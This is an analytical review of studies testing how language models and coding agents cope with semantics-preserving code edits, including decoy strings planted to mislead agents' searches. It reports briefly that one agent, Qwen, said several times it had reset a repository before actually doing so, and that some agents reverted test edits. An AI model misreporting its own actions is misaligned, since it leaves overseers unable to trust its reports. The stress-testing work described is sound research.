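*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* tests models on new inputs for 684 functions from CRUXEval. GPT-5.2 predicted 99.1% of the original outputs correctly but only 79.6% of the outputs for new inputs, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.1% and 99.4%, so the new inputs were not too hard for every model. GPT-5.2 may have memorised the original outputs, or it may have found the automatically altered inputs harder to work through. One way to distinguish these explanations is to count how many of its wrong answers repeat the output for the original input, as Le and colleagues did for renamed programs.

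## What the tests have found on single functions

The clearest results come from output prediction, which three recent studies used on short Python functions. Their main results differ widely. In one, Gemini 3 Pro lost less than 4 percentage points. Another reports losses of up to 70 points, with some of the largest among the best models. Much of the disagreement seems to come from model settings and scoring rather than from the edits themselves. The newest models tested, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, came out in November and December 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about later models.

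### Fourteen models on CRUXEval

In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Claudio Spiess, Prem Devanbu and Earl Barr made two kinds of variant of the 800 functions in CRUXEval, which CodeCrash also used. For the structural variants, they swapped operands, swapped `if` and `else` blocks, exchanged `for` and `while` loops, and inserted dead code. For the renamed variants, they replaced the names in each function with random ones collected from 50 large Python projects, favouring common names. The new names therefore looked ordinary but were unrelated to the function.

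The structural edits follow NatGen, a tool whose C transformations Hort and colleagues rejected because they changed what the code does. Such errors matter little in this task, because Spiess and colleagues checked that each variant still gave the same output on the input used in the question.

The table shows the accuracy of seven of the 14 models, in percent.

| Model | Original | Structural edits | Renamed |
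|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22.5 | 27.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.9 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 8B | 66.1 | 61.7 | 61.3 |
| Nemotron 14B | 68.6 | 57.9 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 87.9 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 76.4 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 95.8 | 98.4 |

Renaming lowered the scores of all 14 models, by 4.3 points on average, or 2.8 points excluding GPT-5.2. Structural edits lowered scores by 4.9 points on average, or 3.5 points excluding GPT-5.2, though three models improved.

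Training a model to reason raised its accuracy more than its robustness. DeepSeek R1 8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B with extra training in reasoning, scored 28 points higher than Llama on the original functions but lost slightly more points to the edits than Llama did. Nemotron 14B, which its developers trained specifically to reason about code, lost almost 11 points to structural edits and only 2.5 to renaming.

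The structural scores may not cover the same functions as the scores on the original code. Each of the 14 structural scores matches a whole number of right answers out of 712, while the open models' scores on the original code match whole numbers out of 800. The most likely reason is that 88 functions had nothing to edit. This hardly matters for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which got nearly every original function right. For Nemotron 14B, the real drop could be between 7 and 19 points, depending on how well the model did on the 88 missing functions.

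### Why GPT-5.2 lost 23 points

GPT-5.2's drop is the most striking result in the study, but the edits probably caused only a small part of it. Spiess and colleagues also tested the model with new inputs and with a different prompt, and its accuracy fell by about as much each time:

| What changed | GPT-5.2's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.2% |
| The function's structure | 76.4% |
| The names | 75.8% |
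| The input | 79.6% |
| The prompt | 76.2% |
| The prompt and the input | 76.0% |

The last three rows cover the 684 functions for which ten new inputs were available. On those functions, GPT-5.2 scored 99.1% with nothing changed.

The new prompt asked the model to keep careful track of types and to report any exception the code would raise. The fifth row used the same functions and inputs as the original benchmark, yet the model still lost 23 points, so it is unlikely that GPT-5.2 did worse on new inputs because they were harder. With the new prompt, its scores on old and new inputs differed by only 0.2 points.

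GPT-5.2 therefore scored between 76% and 80% in every condition except one, and the result that needs explaining is the 99%.

GPT-5.2's settings may explain why it usually scored below 80%. Spiess and colleagues used each company's default settings. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* lists the default reasoning effort as "none", while Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* lists "high" for Gemini 3 Pro. CRUXEval's prompt also tells the model to write only the answer, so GPT-5.2 had to answer without reasoning first, while Gemini could reason at length.

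The same difference could explain why the small GPT-5 Nano beat GPT-5.2 on every kind of changed question. Spiess and colleagues suggest that Nano may be a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it more robust. A simpler possibility is that Nano reasoned before answering. The Japanese post *GPT-5 の Reasoning.effort に何が指定できるか?*, by a developer who tried out the settings, lists Nano's default reasoning effort as "medium".

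GPT-5.2's errors also look like those of a model that has to answer without working through the steps. It was right on all ten new inputs for 56% of the functions, compared with the roughly 10% expected if its errors had been spread evenly and at random. The model evidently failed repeatedly on certain functions, perhaps because they required too much calculation for an immediate answer.

A lack of reasoning can't explain the 99% on the unchanged benchmark, though. CRUXEval has been public since January 2024, so GPT-5.2 may have memorised its questions together with the prompt, and changing any part of the text would then have disrupted its recall. Or the first run may have used different settings, for example with reasoning turned on. Repeating that run with reasoning explicitly turned off would help to decide between these explanations. The model should score about 99% again if it had memorised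 the benchmark, and about 80% if the settings were different.

Under either explanation, the edits should be compared with GPT-5.2's 79.6% on new inputs rather than with 99%, because 79.6% is a better estimate of how well it predicts outputs under these conditions. Compared with that baseline, structural edits and renaming lower its accuracy by only 3 to 4 points, about as much as they lower the other models'.

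### Exceptions and longer runs

More than 800 of the new inputs made a function raise an exception or run for too long. With the original prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right error in 15% of these cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 49% and GPT-5 Nano in 72%. That prompt requires a literal value and doesn't mention exceptions, so a model that follows it closely has no obvious way to report that the code fails. When Spiess and colleagues added an instruction and an example about exceptions, the scores rose to 81%, 98% and 88%, respectively.

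The instruction lowered GPT-5.2's score on new inputs from 79.6% to 76.0%. Most of the drop came from predicting exceptions that wouldn't occur, which the model did in about 4% of the cases it had got right without the instruction.

Spiess and colleagues also counted the decisions in each run of a function, such as whether to enter a loop again or which branch of an `if` to take. Across all 14 models, accuracy fell from 59% on runs with at most one decision to 34% on runs with more than 27, though Gemini 3 Pro did no worse on runs with more decisions. The overall relationship was weak, and functions with many decisions may also be harder for other reasons.

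These results suggest that a structural edit can also lower accuracy by making the computation longer. If a tester puts the body of a loop inside an `if` that is always true, and the loop runs 20 times, the model has 20 more decisions to follow. Recording the number of decisions for both the seed and the variant would help to separate the effect of this added length from the effect of unfamiliarity.

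### Many changed answers, little change in accuracy

*MuCoCo* (Chua, Lwin and Soremekun, 2026) tested seven models with 11 kinds of edit. These included renaming, switching between single and double quotation marks, rewriting loops, and replacing constants with small calculations, such as `1 + 2` for 3. The tasks were output prediction, code generation, multiple-choice questions, and input prediction, where the model sees an output and must find an input that produces it.

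Of about 148,000 pairs of original and edited tasks, 14.8% had inconsistent results. Chua and colleagues count a pair as inconsistent if one answer is right and the other wrong, if both are wrong in different ways, or if only one is in a usable form. About 55% of the inconsistencies were of the first kind, which gives a flip rate, as defined earlier, of roughly 8%, including chance flips.

Most of the edits left average accuracy the same or slightly higher. The exceptions were reordering operands and replacing constants with calculations. In one CRUXEval function, changing `return True` to `return not False` led three models to change their answer from True to False. Average accuracy with this edit was still higher than on unedited programs, but the edit may not be the reason. Chua and colleagues don't score programs that an edit can't change, so this average covers only programs containing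 `True` or `False`, which may be easier than the rest.

| Model | Inconsistent pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 12.7% | 71.9% |
| Codestral | 14.5% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.5% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17.7% | 63.6% |
| GPT-4o | 18.2% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.2% | 50.0% |

Chua and colleagues attribute GPT-5's low flip rate to its reasoning, though they had set its reasoning effort to "minimal". Its 96% accuracy may be enough to explain the result, because a model that is rarely wrong has few chances to get one version of a pair right and the other wrong. If the two answers in each pair were independent, a model with accuracy p would flip on 2p(1 − p) of the pairs, which is 8% for GPT-5 and 50% for Llama. The observed flip rates are 37% of the rate expected under independence for GPT-5, 31% for Qwen and 42% for Llama. By this rough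 measure, GPT-5 is about as consistent as the other two models once accuracy is taken into account.

GPT-5 averaged 96% with minimal reasoning, so the absence of reasoning may not fully explain why GPT-5.2 scored below 80% on CRUXEval. This comparison is only suggestive because the two studies used different prompts and tasks.

Inconsistency varied by task: 6.7% for input prediction, 19.0% for output prediction, 22.4% for multiple-choice questions and 27.2% for code generation. The rate for code generation is high partly because two wrong programs count as inconsistent whenever they fail different tests. For the multiple-choice questions, edits to logic and constants caused inconsistency in 38.5% of pairs, compared with 10.0% for renaming and changes of quotation marks. But edits to logic and constants can only be made where the code contains suitable expressions, so the two figures may be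 based on different questions.

Chua and colleagues also compared their method with Turbulence, a benchmark of hand-written problems with blanks for numbers. Turbulence checks whether a model does equally well when the blanks contain different numbers, while MuCoCo also rewrites the code. They report that MuCoCo's rate of inconsistency was 22% higher, but the figures for individual tasks show no such advantage:

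| Task | Turbulence | MuCoCo |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Input prediction | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Output prediction | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| All tasks | 33.8% | 41.4% |

MuCoCo's overall inconsistency rate is higher than Turbulence's because of its mix of tasks. Output prediction, which has by far the most inconsistency, made up 44% of MuCoCo's pairs and 33% of Turbulence's. Code generation, which has the least, made up 13% of MuCoCo's pairs and 33% of Turbulence's.

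### A reported drop of 70 points

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska published two versions of their study, and the results look very different. In the 2025 version, they tested six models with at most 8 billion parameters on CRUXEval and on 479 questions from LiveCodeBench. When any of four of these models answered wrongly, the researchers told it so and asked again, for up to five rounds.

The table shows the percentage of right answers on LiveCodeBench after three of the five edits. In the last column, a program counts as solved if the model was right on the original or on any of its variants.

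| Model | Original | Renamed | Branches swapped | Loop unrolled | Any version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGemma | 38.6 | 34 | 34 | 32 | 66.8 |
| GraniteCode | 34.0 | 34 | 33 | 27 | 46.8 |
| Llama 3.2 | 41.1 | 35 | 34 | 33 | 64.9 |
| Mistral | 32.0 | 32 | 33 | 33 | 44.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 62.0 | 62 | 55 | 60 | 93.1 |
| SemCoder | 48.0 | 49 | 42 | 48 | 84.6 |

No edit lowered any model's accuracy by more than 8 points on either benchmark. Renaming made no difference to Qwen2.5-Coder's average on LiveCodeBench and raised SemCoder's by a point. But renaming did cause failures in Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's opening example. Both models could predict the output of a short function, Qwen after one correction and SemCoder at once, but both failed when the researchers renamed the variable `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`. Since the averages hardly moved, renaming must have turned wrong answers into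 right ones on other programs.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska base their conclusion about poor robustness mainly on the last column. They argue that a robust model would solve the same programs in every version, so SemCoder's rise from 48% to 84.6% is a sign of instability. The rise does show that many of its answers changed, but this measure counts only gains, so it can only grow as versions are added. Each edit produced up to two variants of each program. A model with a 48% chance of success on each attempt would solve 86% of programs at least once in three independent attempts, even if the edits had no effect.

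The 2026 version tests nine models and reports score drops of up to 70 points. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 did best on the original programs but had some of the largest drops. Loop unrolling caused the biggest losses, leaving every model with roughly a quarter to a third of its original score.

It would be surprising if one edit reduced the scores of strong and weak models by nearly the same proportion. The scoring offers a more likely explanation, though this is an inference from the published tables. Suppose that the tool could unroll a loop in only 30% of the programs, and that the other 70% counted as failures because they had no variant. If a is a model's accuracy and s is the share of programs that the tool could edit, then

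measured score = s × a

apparent drop = (1 − s) × a.

If s = 0.3, a model with 99% accuracy would score about 30% and appear to lose 69 points, even if it solved the unrolled programs as well as the originals. A model with 40% accuracy would score 12% and appear to lose 28 points. The most accurate models would therefore seem the most fragile, as they do in the 2026 results.

In the 2025 figures, loop unrolling changed accuracy by between −8 and +1 points on LiveCodeBench and by between −5 and +2 on CRUXEval. It also added fewer newly solved programs than any other edit, for all six models on both benchmarks. These results are consistent with the tool being able to unroll loops in relatively few programs.

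The scoring could also explain why renaming raises some scores in the 2026 version. A tool can rename variables in almost any program, so most programs would have two renamed variants. If a program counts as solved when the model gets either variant right, a model with a 60% chance on each could score as high as 84%. Knowing how many programs each edit could change, and the scores on those programs before and after the edit, would settle both questions.

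### Right answers with wrong explanations

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also asked the models to explain their answers, and read the explanations for LiveCodeBench. The explanations were flawed for 61% of Llama 3.2's correct answers, 50% of Mistral's, 42% of GraniteCode's, 16% of SemCoder's and 13% of Qwen2.5-Coder's. They describe correct answers with flawed explanations as guesses.

Some of the difference may come from whether a model explains its reasoning before or after it answers. In the published examples, Llama 3.2 and GraniteCode answer first and explain afterwards, so the explanation can't have helped them find the answer. SemCoder and Qwen2.5-Coder work through the program before answering.

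In an example from the 2026 version, GPT-5.2 also gave its answer before doing the calculation. The function finds the largest product of any group of numbers from a list. For the list −4, −5 and −4, the right answer is 20. GPT-5.2 answered 80, a typical mistake for a model that answers before calculating, and then worked out in its explanation that the product of all three numbers is −80. It gave 20 after the researchers told it that its answer was wrong.

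Judging explanations by hand is also difficult. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present two examples of small models correcting themselves through sound reasoning, but both explanations contain errors. In one, Llama 3.2 had to count the whole numbers from 1 to 3 and from 5 to 8. It correctly answered 7, but its explanation lists only 1 and 2 for the first range and four numbers for the second, which makes six. In the other, GraniteCode had to say whether "a" is formed from the first letters of "an" and "apple". It first answered True. After being told that this was wrong, which left only one other possible answer, it switched to False and explained that the first letters are "an", when they are "aa".

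The published percentages may therefore understate how often the reasoning was flawed. They also don't show whether the edits made the reasoning worse, because they come from the models' explanations of unedited programs.

### Detecting vulnerabilities

Models that label functions as vulnerable or safe have been much less stable than the best models are at output prediction. The two small detectors that Hort and colleagues tested changed their labels on about half of the variants. Both were earlier-generation models trained for this one task on a limited set of C functions. Such a model can learn any feature that happens to be more common in the vulnerable examples, even one unrelated to the vulnerability.

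In 2023, Risse and Böhme tested six vulnerability detectors on two datasets and found that semantics-preserving edits lowered the detectors' performance. Training them on edited functions helped when the test used the same kinds of edit, but not when it used other kinds. The detectors seem to have learned to ignore particular edits without learning what makes a function vulnerable. Auto-SPT's results for clone detection followed a similar pattern.

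Risse and Böhme also tested the detectors using developers' vulnerability fixes as contrast edits. They paired each vulnerable function with its fixed version, and the detectors could not reliably tell the two apart.

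## Testing coding agents on rewritten repositories

A model that predicts a function's output sees the whole function and gives one answer, whereas a coding agent works in a repository with hundreds of files and chooses which ones to open. It searches for words from the bug report, reads the files it finds, edits them, runs tests, and tries again if something fails. A condition rewritten to be confusing may affect an agent less, because it can run the code instead of working out the result, but a changed name or error message may affect it more, because it might have searched for the old one. The agent can also clean up the rewritten code or undo the rewrite.

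Many edits have no effect because the agent never sees them. In *RepoMirage*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 opened only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, and at most three in 88%. Edits scattered at random over a large project would therefore mostly miss the code that the agent reads.

Mahmud and colleagues conducted the most detailed study of ordinary edits. Each of their tasks has a repository, a description of an issue, a set of tests and a *gold patch*, which is a reference fix. An agent succeeds if its own patch makes the tests for the issue pass without breaking any that passed before.

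### How the sampler makes a variant

Mahmud and colleagues use 14 transformations, each with the applicability conditions described earlier:

| What changes | Transformations |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Swap branches; split a conjunction; mirror a comparison; negate twice |
| Loops | Rewrite a `for` loop with an explicit iterator; unroll one round of a `while` loop |
| Expressions and names | Swap the operands of an addition or similar operation; split a string; rename a local variable |
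| Wrappers | Add a guard that is always true; add an error handler that passes every error on |
| Inert code | Add a block under `if False`; add a string that nothing reads; add an unused method |

The unread strings and unused methods serve as *decoys*, inert code that contains a word the agent is likely to search for. Suppose an issue mentions the error message "invalid charset". The tool might add that text to an unrelated function:

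```python
def load_theme(path):
    note = "invalid charset"
    return read_json(path)
```

A search for the message now finds this function too. If the variant also splits the real message into `"invalid " + "charset"`, the search finds only the decoy.

A program called the *sampler* makes each variant in four steps:

1. *Transformations.* It draws three of the 14 at random.
2. *Keywords.* If it has drawn a decoy transformation, a language model extracts suitable strings or method names from the issue. The sampler picks up to five of them for each decoy transformation.
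3. *Files.* For each transformation, it draws a probability between 0 and 1 and includes each source file with that probability. It never edits test files, and it always includes the files that the gold patch changes. It adds each decoy keyword to at most ten other files.
4. *Sites.* In each included file, it rewrites 70% of the candidate sites, chosen at random.

Because the sampler draws a new probability for each transformation, some variants differ from the seed in a few places and others throughout. The edits targeted a median of about 7% of source code lines.

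The rule about the gold patch's files directs edits to the files where the agent has to work, but it can't guarantee a change there. A file with no `while` loop, for example, has nothing to unroll. Each transformation appears in only 3 of every 14 variants on average (about 21%), and at least one of the two decoy transformations appears in about 40%.

The sampler doesn't use the agent's results to search for harmful edits, so Mahmud and colleagues describe the measured damage as a lower bound on what a deliberate search could cause.

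Each transformation was checked by applying it separately at every eligible site in three Python projects: the mathematics library SymPy, the SQL checker sqlfluff and the data library xarray. All 42,971 tests across the projects gave the same results as before.

### Small drops and unstable rankings

The study used 28 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 26 from SWE-bench Pro, a newer set of 731 repair tasks. It tested Qwen 3.6-27B, MiniMax M2.5, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each in two scaffolds. *mini-SWE-agent* gives the model a command line and one continuous history, while *OpenCode* adds specialised tools and can hand work to subagents.

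Two scaffolds, four models and two benchmarks make 16 configurations. In each configuration, the agent attempted every seed repository 20 times and each of its 20 variants once, for a total of 17,280 runs. The drops in this table are in percentage points.

| Scaffold and benchmark | Average success on seeds | Average drop | Largest drop for one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Verified | 89.1% | 1.3 | 2.7 (MiniMax) |
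| OpenCode, Verified | 81.2% | 1.9 | 5.5 (Qwen) |
| mini-SWE-agent, Pro | 76.4% | 1.9 | 6.7 (Opus) |
| OpenCode, Pro | 79.3% | 3.7 | 4.2 (Kimi) |

Success fell by about 2 points on average across the 16 configurations, with declines in 13. The 95% interval excluded zero in six configurations. If the edits had no effect and the comparisons were independent, one false alarm would be unsurprising, but the chance of six or more would be less than one in 10,000.

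Results for single tasks also suggest a small overall effect. Of 432 comparisons, one per task in each configuration, 144 showed a drop, 79 showed a gain and the rest showed no change. If the edits had no effect, drops and gains should be about equally common, and a split this uneven would be very unlikely.

Mahmud and colleagues emphasise that the models' robustness ranking changes with the scaffold and the benchmark, a pattern they call a "jagged" frontier. On Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points in mini-SWE-agent, the smallest drop of the four models, but 5.5 in OpenCode, the largest. MiniMax lost 2.7 points in mini-SWE-agent and 0.5 in OpenCode.

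Much of this reversal comes from a single task, a bug in the plotting library seaborn. On that task, MiniMax in OpenCode did 55 points better on the variants, and Qwen in mini-SWE-agent did 35 points better. Without it, MiniMax's drop in OpenCode would be about 2.6 points instead of 0.5, and Qwen's drop in mini-SWE-agent about 1.5 instead of 0.2. The rankings may still differ between scaffolds, but these averages depend too much on single tasks to show this.

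Three tasks similarly account for about two-thirds of the largest drop, the 6.7 points that Opus lost on Pro. The other 23 tasks fell by about 2.5 points on average. Two of the three come from Open Library, an online book catalogue. The third comes from the chat application Element Web and fell by 50 points. Element Web is written mainly in TypeScript, and the transformations apply only to Python files, so the edits probably didn't touch the code that the agent had to repair. Decoys in Python scripts could have disturbed the agent's searches, but the task should be rerun before anyone attributes such a large drop to the edits.

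The models' ranking by success rate was the same on seeds and variants for three of the four combinations of scaffold and benchmark, and in the fourth only two nearly equal models swapped places. A leaderboard would therefore show almost no effect from the edits.

### Higher costs for the same result

The edits raised costs more consistently than they lowered success rates. When Mahmud and colleagues compared only successful runs, cost rose by 4.0% to 22.9% in all eight configurations on Verified. On Pro, it rose by 8.8% to 12.6% in OpenCode and hardly changed in mini-SWE-agent.

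The number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%, so much of the extra cost came from more expensive steps. In 13 of the 16 configurations, the model read more tokens per step. This may be partly because most of the transformations make files longer. The neutral-comment control described earlier would help separate the effect of longer files from the effect of confusion.

Opus in mini-SWE-agent behaved differently on Verified, taking about 20% fewer steps on the variants but writing more than twice as much per step. The number of steps fell on all 28 Verified tasks, but on Pro it fell by only about 1%. The edits varied greatly from one variant to the next, so such a uniform change on one benchmark could come from an unnoticed difference between the two sets of runs instead.

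*Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (Trivedi and Schmitt, 2026) also found that the state of the code affects an agent's efficiency more than its success rate. Trivedi and Schmitt built six pairs of repositories with the same external behaviour, one clean and one messy, and ran Claude Code on 33 tasks, ten times in each version. The success rate didn't differ, but on clean code the agent used 7% to 8% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. Both work for SonarSource, which sells the analysis tool they used to define clean code.

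### What went wrong in individual runs

Mahmud and colleagues closely read 20 transcripts that they had chosen for features such as large drops, high costs or signs that the edits had interfered. The sample therefore illustrates possible problems but doesn't show how common they are.

In one Open Library task, strings added as decoys disrupted Opus's search for a keyword from the issue because several of them appeared in the results. In a task from the web browser qutebrowser, MiniMax avoided the rewritten core files and looked for the same information elsewhere, which took longer.

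Some agents tidied the altered code. In qutebrowser, Opus evaluated the complicated always-true conditions and simplified them in its final patch. This takes extra effort and makes the patch larger, which creates more opportunities for mistakes.

Agents also tidy code that nobody has altered for a test. In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found unrequested restructuring in 21.4% of 3,691 patches that agents wrote for Java projects, and in 36.7% of the developers' own patches. Patches with such changes compiled less often, but they found no significant link between the changes and whether a patch fixed the issue. The agents' patches came from models released in 2025 or earlier. To show that semantics-preserving edits cause tidying, a tester would also need to count it on the unaltered seeds.

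The clearest reasoning error came from Kimi, in a task from the testing tool pytest. After Kimi changed the code, a unit test failed. The code under test contained a log message that the sampler had split in two. Kimi wrongly attributed the failure to the split string instead of its own change, so it submitted the incorrect patch.

Some difficulties were unrelated to the edits. In a task from the forum software NodeBB, the issue required a change that would break an existing unit test but also prohibited altering any tests. Opus, Kimi and Qwen kept switching between patching and checking. In one successful run, the agent saw the same test fail and left its code unchanged. Such a contradiction can make results vary widely between runs, even on identical code.

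### Agents that undo the edits

In another run on qutebrowser, MiniMax checked the project's history, found that the latest commit had introduced the strange code, and restored the earlier version. Qwen did the same in a task from the plotting library Matplotlib, but it reported several times that it had reset the repository before it had done so.

After a reset, the agent is working on the seed program, but its result still counts as a result on the variant. If a share r of agents do this, and the edits would otherwise lower success by Δ, then

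measured drop = (1 − r)Δ.

If the true drop is 10 points and 30% of agents reset, the measured drop is 7 points. The formula assumes that resets are equally likely on every variant, but agents are probably more likely to reset when the edits are conspicuous. The measurement may therefore leave out the variants that would have lowered scores the most.

Mahmud and colleagues found that agents often reset the repository when it contained too many decoys, so they limited decoys to five keywords per transformation and ten files per keyword. These limits make resets less likely but also make the test milder, and the transcripts show that some agents still reset the code.

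A tester could go further by making the variant the repository's only commit, so the agent has no earlier version to restore. The tester would also need to block OpenCode's web search tool, since the agent might use it to find the original code. Searching the transcripts for reset commands would show how many runs to exclude or report separately.

### How the choice of tasks affects the result

Mahmud and colleagues used only tasks that Opus 4.5 had already solved on the original code. This avoids spending money on tasks that no agent can solve, but it leaves out harder tasks, where the edits may have a different effect.

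It can also create a drop by itself. Suppose equivalent versions of a task vary in difficulty, and the original is no easier than the others on average. Selecting tasks that a model solved in their original form favours those whose original version happens to be easy for it. If the success rate has mean μ and variance σ² across versions, and the tester keeps a task after one successful run on the original, the expected success rate on the originals that remain is

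μ + σ²/μ.

With μ = 0.8 and σ² = 0.02, this is 82.5%, while the variants still average 80%. The tester would measure a 2.5-point drop even though rewriting the code did not hurt performance. These values are invented, but the drop is about as large as the average in the study. The bias should be strongest for Opus and weaker for models that find different versions easy. To avoid it, a tester could select tasks by success on an extra variant and then discard that variant.

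Faulty edits could also have caused some of the drop. The researchers didn't run the tests on each finished variant, and their three validation projects don't include Open Library or Element Web, where Opus had its three largest drops on Pro. They could check these cases with fairly little work by testing the gold patch, as described earlier, on the variants where the agent failed.

The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, so newer agents may respond differently. Mahmud and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, their study is the first systematic one of its kind, though *RepoMirage* and a master's thesis from Delft appeared a few months earlier.

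### The Delft thesis

In that thesis, Drăgoi tested Claude Code and Codex on 25 tasks from two Java projects. The main difference from the work of Mahmud and colleagues is that Drăgoi's tool, CodeCocoon, renames classes and methods as well as variables, and updates their uses across the project. GPT-5 mini suggests new names with similar meanings and replaces the old names in the task description. On average, the tool renamed about 900 identifiers per task.

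Drăgoi tested three kinds of variant. The first had only new names, the second added rewritten control flow, and the third also changed the order of methods. Each agent attempted the original and each variant ten times. Claude Code ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and Codex ran on GPT-5.1-Codex. The table shows the change in the average score, in percentage points.

| Variant | Claude Code | Codex |
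|---|---|---|
| New names | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| New names and control flow | +1.6 | +1.3 |
| New names, control flow and method order | +2.1 | +0.1 |

None of these changes was statistically significant in a direct comparison of scores. In a second test, which used only the ranking of the four versions within each task, Claude Code did significantly better on the third kind of variant than on the original. Drăgoi suggests that unfamiliar code made the agent explore more. A simpler explanation may be that, by chance, the code failed to compile in a few more runs on the original. About 4% of Claude Code's runs on the original scored zero for this reason, compared with 2% to 3% on the variants. Among runs that compiled, the scores differed by less than 0.2 points.

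For each task, Drăgoi also tested whether the average scores on the original and the third kind of variant were within 2.5 points of each other. The test confirmed this for 19 of 25 tasks with Claude Code and 13 of 24 with Codex. For the rest, the scores varied too much to tell.

These results are less reassuring because the score is the percentage of tests that pass, not the percentage of issues that the agent fixes. If 195 of a task's 200 tests already pass on the unrepaired code, an agent that changes nothing scores 97.5%. Large changes in the number of fixed issues could therefore produce very small changes in the score. Counting a run as successful only if every required test passes would make the results easier to compare with those of Mahmud and colleagues.

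To save time, Drăgoi renamed identifiers only in the files that the reference solution changed and in files up to two links away from them, so an agent could still recognise the project from the rest of its code.

As in the other studies, the agents showed signs of extra work. On the third kind of variant, Claude Code read 15.7% more lines and Codex 14.3% more, though the first figure comes from only 13 tasks and the second wasn't significant. Costs stayed within 7% of the baseline, but a change of that size is hard to detect because identical runs differ so much. On one fully edited task, ten runs with the same score used between 1.7 million and 19.1 million tokens. The experiment cost about $1,200 and took more than 570 hours of computing time.

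Drăgoi concludes that agents are "most likely robust" in practice, and credits their ability to run code and correct mistakes. Drăgoi compares this with a study by de Koning and colleagues, in which similar edits reduced the repair success of seven models working without tools by 4.1% to 16.0%. But those models were older, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of tools from that of a better model.

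### Larger changes to the repository

Two other studies found larger drops by changing how the parts of a project refer to one another. Li and colleagues made three changes around the file that needed repair:

- They replaced direct imports of libraries with a chain of four intermediate files.
- They renamed the target file, put a package with its old name in its place to load it, and added similar-looking decoy files nearby.
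- They moved constants out of the code into separate data files.

Every variant was checked with the project's tests. Across eight models in mini-SWE-agent, average success on SWE-bench Verified fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, and the average number of files opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 75.2% to 63.2%, while Qwen3-Coder-Next fell from 69.2% to 42.6%.

These edits preserve what the program does but make the task harder for people too, since an engineer would have to follow the chain of imports and rule out the decoy files. The drop therefore shows that the agents have trouble piecing together a complicated layout, but it isn't evidence that they had relied on superficial clues. In a separate task, Li and colleagues deleted links from the import chains and asked agents to restore them. GPT-5 succeeded in 11% of cases, and in 82% when the prompt explained how the repository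 had been rearranged.

*Schrödinger's Code Repository* describes a way to change the names an agent sees throughout a project, including paths, classes and functions, without rewriting any code. A program between the agent and the repository translates everything the agent reads and every command it sends. The agent might see a class called `LedgerSuite` where the code contains `QuerySet`. Resetting the repository doesn't bring back the familiar names.

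The researchers also reworded the issues, reordered definitions within files and had an agent rewrite code near the bug. They ran the project's tests on each reordered or rewritten repository and kept it only if the original bug remained and the other tests still passed. The table shows the drop in success on SWE-bench Verified, in percentage points.

| Change | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
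|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded issue | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| New names and paths | 7.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Reordered definitions | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| Rewritten code near the bug | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| All four | 8.4 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

Renaming caused most of the loss. This may help explain why Mahmud and colleagues found smaller drops, since they renamed only local variables, and only in about a fifth of their variants. Reordering and rewriting had effects close to their average drop of about 2 points.

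*Schrödinger's Code Repository* reports its largest drop, 14.4 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 300 tasks that the researchers selected because models seemed to have memorized them. In a preliminary test, they gave models only parts of each issue and no access to the code. Every model produced details it hadn't been given on more than 65% of the tasks, and reproduced specific content from the fix or its tests on more than 18%.

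With all four changes applied, the agents spent more than 80% of their extra actions finding and reading code. In one Django task, the agent took 217 actions instead of 37 but produced the same patch.

To test whether the changes simply made tasks harder, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release. It solved 17.3% (19 tasks) with or without the changes, which suggests that its score dropped on the older tasks because it lost familiar clues. But if the changes had reduced its score by about a quarter, as they did on SWE-bench Verified, it would have solved only four or five fewer tasks, and chance could easily mask a difference of that size.
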